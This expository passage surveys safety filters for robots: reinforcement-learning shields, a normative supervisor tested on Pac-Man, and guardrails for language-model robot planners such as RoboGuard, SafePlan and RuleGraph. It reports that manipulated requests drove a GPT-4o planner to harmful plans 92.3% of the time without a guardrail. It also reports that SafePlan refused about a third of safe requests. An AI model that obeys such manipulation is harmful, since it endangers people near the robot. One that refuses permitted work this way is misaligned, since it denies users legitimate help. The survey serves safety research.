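A shield can limit the list of actions that the policy chooses from, or it can let the policy choose and then correct an unsafe choice. The robot never pushes anyone in either case, but the policy learns different things. In the soup case, let going round the person earn 6 and waiting earn 4, and let the correcting shield turn every push into going round:

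| Shield | Value the policy learns for a push | If somebody removes the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Limits the list | None | The robot may push, depending on the value the policy started with |
| Corrects, with a penalty of 10 | −10 | The robot goes round, at least in situations where the policy has met the penalty |
| Corrects, without a penalty | 6, the reward for going round | The robot may push, because both actions have the same value |

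Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that a correcting shield must stay on after training. Penalizing unsafe actions doesn't guarantee that the final policy will be free of them. Without a penalty, the best policy can easily include unsafe actions, which Alshiekh and colleagues accept because the shield always replaces those actions. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action that the robot actually carried out. The policy then learns nothing about pushing, as with a shield that limits the list of available actions.

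Penalties make the policy less dependent on the shield, but they can also make it worse at its task. In one experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a simulated robot had to visit two areas of a grid without hitting the walls or a moving opponent. In some versions, the policy submitted a ranked list of three actions, and the shield took the first safe one. Only the version with a ranked list and no penalty found the best route.

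Shielded policies often learn faster too, because they waste no attempts on accidents. In a driving simulation, the shielded policy learned sooner and never crashed, while the policy without a shield was still crashing at the end of training. But shields can be too strict. Koenighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver a package between buildings, with a 5 per cent chance at each step that the wind would blow it off course. Shields that allowed a 3 or 5 per cent risk of a crash over 20 steps led to faster learning and higher rewards than no shield. A shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on a long detour and lowered its final reward.

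Changing a shield can cause problems, just as removing it can. If a hospital adds a rule, the shield enforces it at once, but the policy may keep choosing routes that the rule now blocks. If the hospital drops a rule, the robot can immediately carry out actions that the policy has never tried, or has valued only by the results of the actions the shield substituted for them. The usual proof that a learning method settles on the best policy also requires the shield's corrections to stay the same.

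### The normative supervisor

A program cannot compute a shield for a situation with no safe action, and ordinary temporal logic is poorly suited to duties that arise only when a rule is broken. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built a filter that can still choose an action when every option breaks a rule. It uses a theorem prover for a deontic logic whose rules can have exceptions.

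They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player's character eats food pellets in a maze while two ghosts wander about. The ghosts normally kill Pac-Man, but after he eats a "power pellet" they become scared, and he can eat them for extra points. The team added an "ethical" rule against eating ghosts. Before each move, the filter works as follows:

1. It receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the available moves.
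2. The prover applies the ban to each move. Going north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost could reach the same cell.
3. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves, and the policy picks the most valuable of the rest.
4. If every move breaks a rule, the supervisor gives each one a score, which is the number of rules it obeys minus the number it breaks. The policy then chooses among the moves with the highest score.

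This score treats all rules as equally important, whereas Ethan, the program for unmanned aircraft, ranks its principles.

The team used a policy that had learned to eat ghosts for points. They first ran 100 games with each set of rules and later 1,000:

| Games | Rules | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 87% | 1,504 | 1.70 |
| 100 | Eat no ghosts | 92% | 1,212 | 0 |
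| 100 | Eat no blue ghosts | 94% | 1,414 | 0.80 (0.01 blue) |
| 1,000 | None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| 1,000 | Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | Eat no ghosts and avoid the power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |

The ban on eating ghosts lowered the score, mostly because ghosts are worth many points, but it hardly affected how often Pac-Man won. In 1,000 games, he ate 43 ghosts, compared with about 1,740 without the ban. Nearly all of these violations happened when he was in a corridor with a scared ghost on each side. The team proved that this and one kind of dead end were the only situations in which every move broke the rule.

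In the test that protected only blue ghosts, the logs also contained a false accept. If Pac-Man and a ghost reached a power pellet together, the ghost became scared at that moment and Pac-Man ate the ghost, although it had not been scared when the supervisor checked the move.

In the last row of the table, the filter perfectly enforced a rule that the policy had never learned, which made the policy almost useless. Pac-Man doesn't need the power pellets to win, but without them he could not scare off the ghosts that trapped him. The policy also kept recommending moves towards the pellets. When the supervisor removed such a move, the next best move was sometimes to stand still, so he waited there until a ghost caught him.

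The prover took about 1 millisecond on average, and choosing a lesser evil took about 46 milliseconds, which is fast enough for many robots. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes a version with a different reasoning program, so engineers can replace the logic without replacing the policy. But Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that the game offers few chances to test meaningful ethical rules. The facts in the game are also certain and complete, unlike a care robot's sensor data.

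### From filtering actions to training on the rules

The supervisor's main weakness is that the policy ignores the rules when it looks ahead. The group gives the example of a driverless car that heads for a private road it is not allowed to use. The supervisor makes it turn back at the entrance, whereas a policy that had learned the rule would have taken another route from the start. If the road leading there is one-way, the car has to break a rule whatever it does.

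*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) therefore uses the supervisor during training to penalise the policy for breaking a rule. In a small version of Pac-Man with one ghost, using the supervisor only as a filter had greatly reduced the share of games won. Training with the penalties and then keeping the filter on improved performance substantially, and Pac-Man met fewer situations where he had to break the rule.

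But a policy trained with equal penalties cannot learn to choose the lesser evil. In another test by the group, a merchant was supposed to stay out of a dangerous area and, if attacked there, to negotiate. The trained policy entered the area and fought, because fighting carried the same penalty as negotiating and earned more. The group addressed this by also counting how many rules each action breaks.

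Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, replaced the theorem prover with a small monitor for each rule. A monitor keeps track of what has happened so far, so it can handle deadlines such as "bring the medicine within ten minutes of the request". The reward for each step becomes

*R*′ = *R* − (sum of *r*ᵢ for every rule *i* that the robot breaks at this step),

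where *R* is the ordinary reward and *r*ᵢ is the penalty for breaking rule *i*. An earlier method of this kind rewarded compliance instead, which can encourage a robot to waste time. A robot that earned a point for every minute it let a patient sleep could do well by standing outside the door all night.

The penalties are hard to choose, and the designers originally set them by trial and error. In 2025 the group introduced a version that treats each rule as a separate goal with its own rank, as an article on AIhub explains. An algorithm can then calculate penalties large enough to enforce the ranking, but only in environments small enough for the program to store a value for every action in every state. A maze with 55 food pellets is too large, because the pellets alone can be present or absent in 2⁵⁵ combinations, about 36 million billion.

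Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, handle a maze of that size by using neural networks to estimate the values. They search for suitable penalties by trying many combinations. They also relax the strict ranking, because when some risk of breaking the top rule is unavoidable, a policy may ignore its task and every other rule to reduce that risk slightly. In their version, a large improvement on a lower rule can outweigh a tiny loss on a higher one. This seems more sensible for a care robot, which always has some small chance of bumping into somebody, but designers again have to decide how much compliance with one rule to give up for another.

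Training on the rules also changes the evidence engineers can offer. A shield comes with a proof that holds if its model is right, but for a neural network trained with penalties, engineers mainly have test results showing how often it broke a rule.

### A governor with a learned risk estimate

All these methods assume that the program has the relevant facts, such as whether a ghost is scared. A robot may have to learn to recognise such facts from examples, and some designers train part of the filter itself.

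Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut's 2026 governor for a robot arm is one example. They call it neuro-symbolic because it combines a learned classifier with a fixed rule. The classifier reads a description of the arm's task and estimates the probability *p* that the task is unsafe. The rule blocks the task if the risk score *R* reaches a threshold.

The classifier takes only text as input, so "Hand over the cup" gets the same score whether the cup is empty or full of boiling water, unless the description mentions the water. The designers intend the governor to evaluate a task's purpose, and they leave collisions and other physical hazards to ordinary safety controllers.

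The score *R* includes terms for the classifier's uncertainty and the variance of its outputs, which are meant to make it more cautious than *p* alone. The classifier has only two outputs, *p* and 1 − *p*, so both terms depend entirely on *p*. *R* rises steadily with *p*, from about 0.1 when *p* is 0 to about 0.7 when *p* is 1, so a threshold on *R* blocks exactly the same tasks as some threshold on *p*.

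The classifier's confidence is a more serious problem. The scores clustered at 0.10–0.15 and 0.65–0.70, which correspond to values of *p* below about 11 per cent and above about 93 per cent. So the classifier was nearly certain about many tasks, although it was wrong about 27 per cent of the examples held back from training. During training, its loss, which measures how little probability it gave to the right answers, fell from 0.62 to below 0.05 on the training examples but rose from 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on the held-out ones. Always answering "50 per cent" would have given a loss of 0.69.

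Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut recognise this as overfitting, meaning that the classifier partly memorised its examples, but say it suits the governor's purpose as a conservative safety filter. The classifier does not seem conservative, however, since it accepted a larger share of the unacceptable acts than it rejected of the acceptable ones.

They tested the whole governor on descriptions of simulated tasks with different hazards and people at different distances. They report that tasks with a risk of physical harm consistently got high scores and made the arm move to its safe pose, but they don't give the threshold or the number of tasks the governor handled correctly. The paper demonstrates a design but gives little evidence that this version is reliable.

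### GRACE and the separation of morals from goals

GRACE, another architecture from 2026, also combines a learned risk estimate with explicit reasoning about obligations. According to *Mechanical Conscience*, it separates moral reasoning from the pursuit of goals so that people can understand and contest its decisions.

This separation could make mistakes easier to correct. If the robot arm's governor wrongly blocks a task, nobody can tell whether the classifier misinterpreted the description or learned a bad moral rule, because one network does both jobs. A system that separates them might record the fact "a person is in the way" and the rule "do not push people". A care-home resident could then object that there was only a coat on the chair, or that she had asked for a push to help her stand up.

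A planner with a single weighted score can trade a moral rule for speed. Separation also prevents the part that pursues goals from doing this, but it does not make the learned estimate more accurate.

### Which guarantees survive

Suppose engineers prove that a robot never carries out a task when *R* is at or above the threshold. The proof still holds if a neural network calculates *R*, because it covers only the comparison and what the robot does next. But people care about whether the robot ever carries out a harmful task, and for that the engineers can only give error rates measured on test examples. Those rates may be much worse in a new building or with different patients.

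Ordinary shields have the same limitation. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a robot out of every state marked "collision", but cannot ensure that a vision system recognises the object ahead. If the model wrongly labels a state harmless, the shield will let the robot enter it.

A less obvious weakness of the original design by Alshiekh and colleagues is that the shield permits every action once the surroundings do something that the model rules out. The shield has to work only where the model is correct, so the calculation then counts the robot as having won. That is reasonable in a proof but dangerous in a robot, which should become more careful when something unexpected happens. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback, such as braking or landing, for when the robot is outside the states from which the shield can guarantee safety. The same fallback would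 make sense whenever the model turns out to be wrong.

Another approach is to learn the model. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) presents a shield based on a model inferred while the policy is learning. This helps when nobody can describe the surroundings in advance, but the shield presumably offers little protection against a danger until there is evidence of it.

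Training a policy behind a learned filter can also raise the filter's error rate. If the classifier misses pushes in dim light and pushing saves time, the policy earns more reward in dim rooms and may learn to prefer them. The filter would then make more errors overall, even if its accuracy in each room stayed the same. Engineers should therefore measure the error rate again with the trained policy rather than rely on a test from before training.

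### Whether a well-trained policy still needs the filter

A policy that has learned the rules can avoid actions that would make a later violation unavoidable, and it is less likely to get stuck when the filter removes its top-ranked action. It also works without a theorem prover or a second set of calculations before each action. If the policy breaks a rule only once in a million actions, a filter that often rejects actions by mistake might do more harm than good, because nearly every action it removed would be harmless.

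But a rate of one in a million is hard to establish. Even after a million test actions without a violation, the true rate could plausibly still be two or three in a million, and the test would provide little evidence about unfamiliar situations. Without the filter, a hospital would also lose separate, explicit rules that it can change without retraining the policy.

When a robot could cause serious harm, it is usually better to train the policy on the rules and also keep the filter on, as in the 2022 Pac-Man experiment. The policy then needs few corrections, and the filter can catch some of its remaining mistakes. This works best if the policy and the filter do not rely on the same camera and the same network to recognise people.

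Engineers can measure how much a policy depends on its filter by switching the filter off in a simulator and counting the violations. Once the robot is in service, they should track how often the filter intervenes. A sudden rise could mean that the robot has encountered something new, a sensor has failed, or somebody has changed a rule. Without a filter, they might not learn of the problem until the robot had hurt someone.

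## Filters around language models that write robot plans

A robot that plans with a language model can accept almost any request in ordinary words. This makes the robot more useful but its filter harder to write, because engineers cannot list the goals in advance.

### From a request to a plan

The language model receives the request, a description of the scene and a list of functions the robot can carry out. In one typical system, the functions include going to a place, inspecting an object and asking the user a question. The scene description is a text map that lists objects and places and how they connect. The model then writes a sequence of function calls. For "take the soup to the dining room", it might write calls to go to the kitchen, pick up the soup, go to the dining room and put the soup on the table. Other software turns each call into movement, and the model can revise the rest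 of the plan when the robot finds something new.

A search planner tracks what must be true before each action. A language model instead writes the plan piece by piece, choosing each piece from learned probabilities. Its plan can therefore include an object that is not in the room or a step that requires a closed drawer to be open.

The finished plan consists of known functions, so a program can still test it against rules. Deciding what the rules should forbid is difficult. A home with 200 objects and 200 places to put them has 40,000 possible placements, and whether one is harmful often depends on the circumstances. *SafePlan* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of putting a basketball on a grandmother's seat. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), picking up a chainsaw may be right for a demolition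 robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table.

A fixed list would have to cover all these combinations and circumstances. Many designers therefore write a few general rules, such as "do not harm anyone", and use a second language model to work out what those rules forbid in the current scene.

### Turning general rules into formulas

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe a guardrail called RoboGuard that tests finished plans. It works in four steps:

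1. Engineers give RoboGuard's language model the robot's list of functions and some general rules. In the main tests, the rules were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically and to avoid hazardous areas.
2. While the robot is working, the model receives the current map. It reasons about each rule in turn and writes formulas in temporal logic. It never receives the user's request.
3. A program combines the formulas into an automaton, a simple machine that keeps track of whether a sequence of actions satisfies them.
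4. The program runs the plan through the automaton. If the plan satisfies the formulas, the robot may carry it out. If not, the program returns the safety formulas in place of the plan.

If the map shows a person in the hall, for example, the model might write G(not go to hall), which means the robot must never go there. For a rule against blocking an exit, the model can write a formula that lets the robot go to the exit but requires it to leave later.

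The formulas change with the map. In one test on a physical robot, the request was to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard wrote no formula about them and let the robot explore. When the robot detected a person, RoboGuard added a formula that stopped it from driving to that person's location.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the program never passes a plan that violates the formulas. Like the proofs about ethical layers, this proof doesn't show that the formulas are right.

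Deliberate manipulation of a language-model planner is a known risk, and the tests included this worst case as well as plain requests. The planner was GPT-4o, working mostly with simulated maps of offices and outdoor areas. The team wrote 70 requests covering seven kinds of harm and tried each in three settings:

| Test | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful plans carried out after a plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
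| Harmful plans carried out after manipulation | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 100% | 100% |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only ten kinds of task, such as inspecting a plant or counting chairs, and none comes close to breaking a rule. If RoboGuard blocked one in ten kinds of harmless task, a random set of ten would still include none of the blocked kinds about 35% of the time.

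RoboGuard's failures came from missing or wrong formulas. Some tests, for example, required its model to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In an office building, step-by-step reasoning reduced the share of manipulated requests that led to harmful plans from 12.8% to 4.3%.

The team also adapted the rules to different jobs. For a disaster robot, they dropped the privacy rule and added one against obstructing rescuers. The robot still completed every harmless task, and the guardrail let through 2.5% of the harmful plans after manipulation. Changing a few sentences is much easier than rewriting a list of forbidden actions, but someone still has to check that the model turns the new sentences into the right formulas.

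### Removing bad steps as the model writes

*SELP*, by Wu, Xiong and colleagues, applies temporal logic while the planner is still generating the plan. It takes its constraints from the user's command, such as "do not visit landmark A before landmark B".

First, a language model translates the command into a formula. It paraphrases the command 20 times and writes ten formulas for each paraphrase. A program groups the formulas that mean the same thing and keeps the largest group. This vote raised the share of correct translations from 88.4% to 98.0% for drone commands and from 87.4% to 95.2% for robot arm commands.

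If the errors were independent, a vote among 200 formulas with an average accuracy of 88 per cent would almost never be wrong. The remaining errors probably come from commands that the model misreads the same way each time, so more votes would not correct them.

The planner then writes the plan one step at a time. Before each step, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation. If a continuation would make it impossible to satisfy the formula, a program sets its probability to zero and scales up the others. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the robot must not go to landmark A yet:

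| Next destination | Planner's probability | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark A | 0.75 | 0 |
| Landmark B | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Landmark D | 0.04 | 0.16 |

This is the same idea as pruning partial plans in a search. The team also trained the planner on examples of efficient plans that obeyed their constraints.

They tested SELP on 500 tasks for a simulated drone and 500 for a simulated robot arm, each with one to five constraints:

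| Method | Drone plans that met the specification | Arm plans that met the specification | Average planning time (drone, arm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 37.6% | 30.8% | 2.2 s, 4.1 s |
| Safety Chip, which tests each step and asks GPT-4 to replace bad ones | 84.4% | 73.2% | 28.1 s, 52.3 s |
| SELP without the correction | 80.8% | 69.6% | 2.9 s, 3.5 s |
| SELP | 95.2% | 93.6% | 6.4 s, 7.6 s |

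About one plan in 20 still failed to meet the specification. SELP completed all of the drone tasks and 99.4% of the arm tasks, not counting constraint violations. The comparison with Safety Chip also shows that going back to a model after each bad step can be slow, and 28 seconds is too long to wait for a plan when a person is walking towards an open hatch.

Wu and colleagues call a plan safe if it follows the user's command, so SELP's safety rate does not measure how often the robot would hurt somebody. If the command were harmful, SELP would help the robot follow it exactly. To make it an ethical filter, engineers would have to add their own rules to the formula. They would also need access to the planner's probabilities, while RoboGuard needs only the finished plan.

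*SafeInferCom* (2026) is a compromise between these designs. It pauses a language model partway through its reasoning, prompts it for the plan its reasoning so far would lead to, and runs that plan through a formal checker, which can catch a bad plan early. The guarantee depends on the task description, so it does not cover hazards that the description omits or the robot's camera misses.

### Screening requests

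SafePlan checks a request before any plan is made. A language model breaks the request into actions, people, objects and places, then checks it at three levels: laws and social values, an organisation's policies, and harm to particular people, such as someone with an allergy. SafePlan refuses the request if the model finds a violation at any level, and otherwise treats it as permissible. For example, it should refuse a request to hand hot water to a two-year-old.

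For an accepted request, the model writes conditions that must hold before and after each step. For example, before the robot picks up a cup, it must be next to the cup with its hand empty, and afterwards it must be holding the cup. Other conditions must hold throughout, such as no object disappearing. A model uses the conditions to write the robot's program, and the system then checks the program against them. If the system still finds faults after three checks, it blocks the program.

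Obi and colleagues tested the first stage on 494 unsafe and 127 safe requests, each with a description of the scene. They compared it with the same models using an ordinary prompt:

| Model | Unsafe requests accepted, ordinary prompt | Unsafe requests accepted, SafePlan | Safe requests refused, SafePlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.3% | 7.1% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 74.3% | 6.3% | 38.6% |
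| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.8% | 7.7% | 42.5% |

With the ordinary prompt, none of the models refused a safe request. SafePlan stopped most of the unsafe requests but also about a third of the safe ones.

Wrongful refusals would be a bigger problem in a real home, where most requests are harmless. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 requests are unsafe and the rates for GPT-4o stay the same. SafePlan would reduce the unsafe requests accepted from about seven to fewer than one, but it would also refuse about 382 harmless requests, or more than 50 for each additional unsafe request stopped.

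Refusing a request is also more restrictive than removing a plan, because the planner can't then look for a harmless way to do the task, such as letting the water cool or giving it to the child's parent. Care tasks were especially difficult for SafePlan. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, it accepted 28.9% of the unsafe requests for assistance, compared with 4.7% of those that involved handling objects.

The evidence for the later checks is weaker. The team chose 18 household tasks known to cause errors, such as those involving missing objects or skills the robot lacked. The average success rate rose from 22% with GPT-4o alone to between 84% and 95% with SafePlan. But blocking a faulty program counted as a success, so on the tasks about objects in the scene, SafePlan scored 100% with two of the models without carrying out any of them. The test measured whether programs crashed in the simulator, so it doesn't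 show how many harmful plans the conditions would stop.

### Constitutions in plain language

Designers can also leave the rules in ordinary language and ask a model whether a plan or an instruction breaks them. Google DeepMind's AutoRT, a system for directing groups of robots, gave its language model a constitution, which is a written list of rules for the model to follow when criticising its own proposals. People wrote the rules by hand. Sermanet and colleagues objected that such a list could not cover the huge number of rare dangers, so they used models to generate constitutions from data:

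1. They start with a photograph of an ordinary scene, such as a robot in an office.
2. A model suggests a change that would create a danger, such as adding a small child, and an image generator makes the change.
3. A model writes good, bad and neutral instructions for the scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones.
4. The team assembles rules from many scenes into a constitution.

A model was also used to amend the rules. It searches for a situation where a rule gives the wrong answer, then rewrites the rule to cover it. For example, a ban on touching people might gain an exception for helping somebody stand up.

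The same project produced the ASIMOV benchmark, which draws on images of this kind and on hospital reports of injuries. People voted on whether instructions were undesirable, and the team measured how often models agreed with the votes. Agreement reached 84.3% with the best generated constitution, higher than with any of the human-written constitutions or with no constitution. Amendments raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

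A score of 84.3% means disagreement with people on about one question in six. Not all of these disagreements involve danger, because "undesirable" also covers matters of preference. A constitution gives less assurance than RoboGuard's formulas in one respect, because a model makes a new judgement each time it applies the rules, whereas a program can guarantee that it applies formulas as written. However, people can read and edit a constitution without knowing formal logic, and it can use words like "carefully" that are hard to put in a formula.

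Google DeepMind has since introduced a harder version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). It adds videos and questions about the limits of a particular robot's body. Models performed differently on text than on other kinds of input, which matters because a robot has to recognise most dangers from its cameras. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for regulating robots, every leading model in the 2025 study, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together.

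Models have improved since 2025. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a planning model refuses to use other software unsafely and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Google DeepMind's documentation for the new planning model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), reports "significant gains" in following safety instructions and monitoring people nearby. It also tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including health care. Under those terms, a hospital could not rely on the model to care for patients, even with a constitution.

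### Finishing the safe part of a task

Many requests contain several tasks. If one is harmful, a guardrail that accepts or refuses the whole request either allows the harm or loses the useful tasks. In October 2026, Taheri, Taban and colleagues, in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), introduced RuleGraph, which tries to complete only the safe tasks:

1. A language model turns six general principles into rules for the current scene, such as "never touch a person while holding a knife".
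2. It splits the request into tasks and judges each in context. If several harmless tasks would be dangerous together, it removes as few as possible to prevent the danger.
3. It writes a new goal containing only the remaining tasks, and refuses the request if no safe goal is left.
4. For each relevant rule, it writes a plan that reaches the goal and obeys that rule. A simulator checks that the plan is possible, and a separate call to the model judges whether it obeys the rule.
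5. It combines the plans in pairs. Each new plan has to obey the rules of both plans it came from, and the process continues until one plan obeys all the rules.

The "graph" is the network of plans and their combinations. The model that judges a plan never receives the planner's explanation of why the plan is safe, so a persuasive explanation cannot influence the judgment.

The team tested 97 long requests, most of which mixed useful tasks with a harmful one. They wrote the harmful parts to get past a planner without a guardrail. A request counted as handled correctly if the robot completed every legitimate task and nothing harmful, or refused a request that was entirely harmful. All the systems used GPT-4o:

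| System | Harmful outcome | Request handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 100% | 0% |
| Planner with one model reviewing the plan | 14.4% | 18.6% |
| RoboGuard | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| RuleGraph with one plan for all rules | 2.1% | 67.0% |
| Full RuleGraph | 0% | 83.5% |

One request was to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven on with its door open. SafePlan flagged the danger and rejected the whole request, including the part about the mitt. RoboGuard's model generated a formula that forbade turning the oven *off*, so the dangerous plan passed. With RuleGraph, the robot put the mitt on the counter and never turned the oven on. Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard to a wrong formula.

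Most of the improvement seems to come from splitting the request and rewriting the goal. RuleGraph handled 67.0% of requests correctly without separate plans for each rule, and the graph added 16.5 percentage points. The team designed the 97 requests to expose a weakness that the other guardrails were not built to address, so the comparison favours RuleGraph. Zero in 97 trials also doesn't rule out a low failure rate, because a system that failed 3% of the time would produce the same result in about one such test in 20. However, RuleGraph completed all 40 requests in a separate harmless set, so it doesn't avoid harm by refusing everything.

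The extra planning takes more computation. If eight rules apply and no two plans are identical, RuleGraph starts with eight plans and combines them into four, then two, then one. Each of these 15 plans needs at least one call to write it and one to judge it, so RuleGraph makes at least 30 calls. If every plan needed the maximum of seven attempts, it could make 210, while RoboGuard makes one. That many calls may be acceptable when a robot is tidying a room, but probably not when somebody is about to fall.

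RuleGraph also changes what the robot is trying to do, which goes beyond removing plans. If the robot leaves out part of a request, it should tell the person. Otherwise, someone who asked it to air the cellar and then bring the soup might be wrong about whether the hatch is open.

### Separate guardrails or safety training

Designers can also train the planner to avoid producing harmful plans. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) trains a language model on examples of safe plans, then rewards it for producing plans that pass automatic checks. The trained models rarely broke safety rules, even on problems that were not used in training. *SLoSa* (2026) applies a similar method to models small enough to run on a robot's own computer. The reward depends on whether a plan is unreadable, includes impossible actions, breaks safety rules, misses the goal or succeeds, so the model can learn from partial improvements.

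Unlike a filter, training can lead the planner to propose safe plans that it would otherwise have missed.

In February 2026, Kim and colleagues argued that safety built into the planner is not enough and that separate guardrails are necessary. Robots in homes and public places face many kinds of rare dangers, and people's expectations of robots change over time. Training data rarely include disasters, so a planner will probably make some serious mistakes. If the only safeguards are inside the planner, nothing can stop such a mistake from reaching the motors.

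These points make a strong case for an external check, but they support a learned guardrail less well than a simple one, because disasters missing from the planner's training data may also be missing from the guardrail's. As with learned policies, whether a guardrail is worth its false rejects also depends on how often the trained planner fails, which is hard to know in advance.

The two filters that Kim and colleagues propose, one for plans and one for movements, can also make a robot too cautious if they don't work together. In their example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks into the room. A rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and leave the robot standing with the pan. They suggest that the plan filter should first check whether the movement filter can keep the robot far enough from the child, for example a metre away instead of the usual 30 centimetres.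 If it can, the robot goes round the child and puts the pan down.

Designers can use both methods. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes models that reason about safety before acting and also trigger separate systems for physical safety, such as collision avoidance. But if engineers use the same checker to train the planner and to test its plans in use, a rule missing from the checker will be missing from both stages.

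### When the planner and the checker make the same mistake

A planner and a filter built on similar models may miss the same danger. RoboGuard's tests used GPT-4o for both the planner and the guardrail, and RuleGraph's main tests used it for every component.

Suppose 10 per cent of a planner's proposals are dangerous and the checker misses 5 per cent of dangerous plans in general. If the checker's mistakes have nothing to do with the planner's, 0.5 per cent of all proposals will be dangerous and still pass. The result is much worse if some of the dangerous plans come from blind spots that the two models share:

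| Share of dangerous plans that come from a shared blind spot | Proposals that are dangerous and pass |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1.45% |
| 50% | 5.25% |

The calculation assumes that the checker misses every dangerous plan in a shared blind spot and 5 per cent of the others. If half of the dangerous plans fall in shared blind spots, the robot would carry out about ten times as many of them as it would if the checker missed only 5 per cent overall.

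A model can still catch many of its own mistakes. In the RuleGraph tests, having GPT-4o review its own plans reduced harmful outcomes from 100% to 14.4%. One reason may be that judging a plan is easier than writing one, because a reviewer only has to answer a question about safety, whereas a planner has to identify dangers while working on the task. This fits the results from Farag and colleagues, in which a model identified nearly all unsafe actions but often included them in its own plans.

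Kim and colleagues recommend that a guardrail share as little as possible with the planner, including training data and objectives, but they acknowledge that this is hard to achieve with large models. Buying the planner and the guardrail from different companies does not guarantee independence, because both models may have learned from much of the same material. Kim and colleagues call for ways to measure how often two models fail together. One simple measure would be the share of the planner's dangerous plans that the guardrail misses. Testing the guardrail on a general collection of dangerous plans could make it look much better than it would be in a robot that uses that planner.

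Designers can also give the planner and the guardrail different information. RoboGuard withholds the user's request from its guardrail, so a misleading request cannot affect both models directly. But both models use the same map, so they share its mistakes. If the robot's vision system mistakes an open cellar hatch for a dark rug, a sensor that measures the distance to the floor could still stop the robot at the edge, because it can detect a drop without recognising the hatch.
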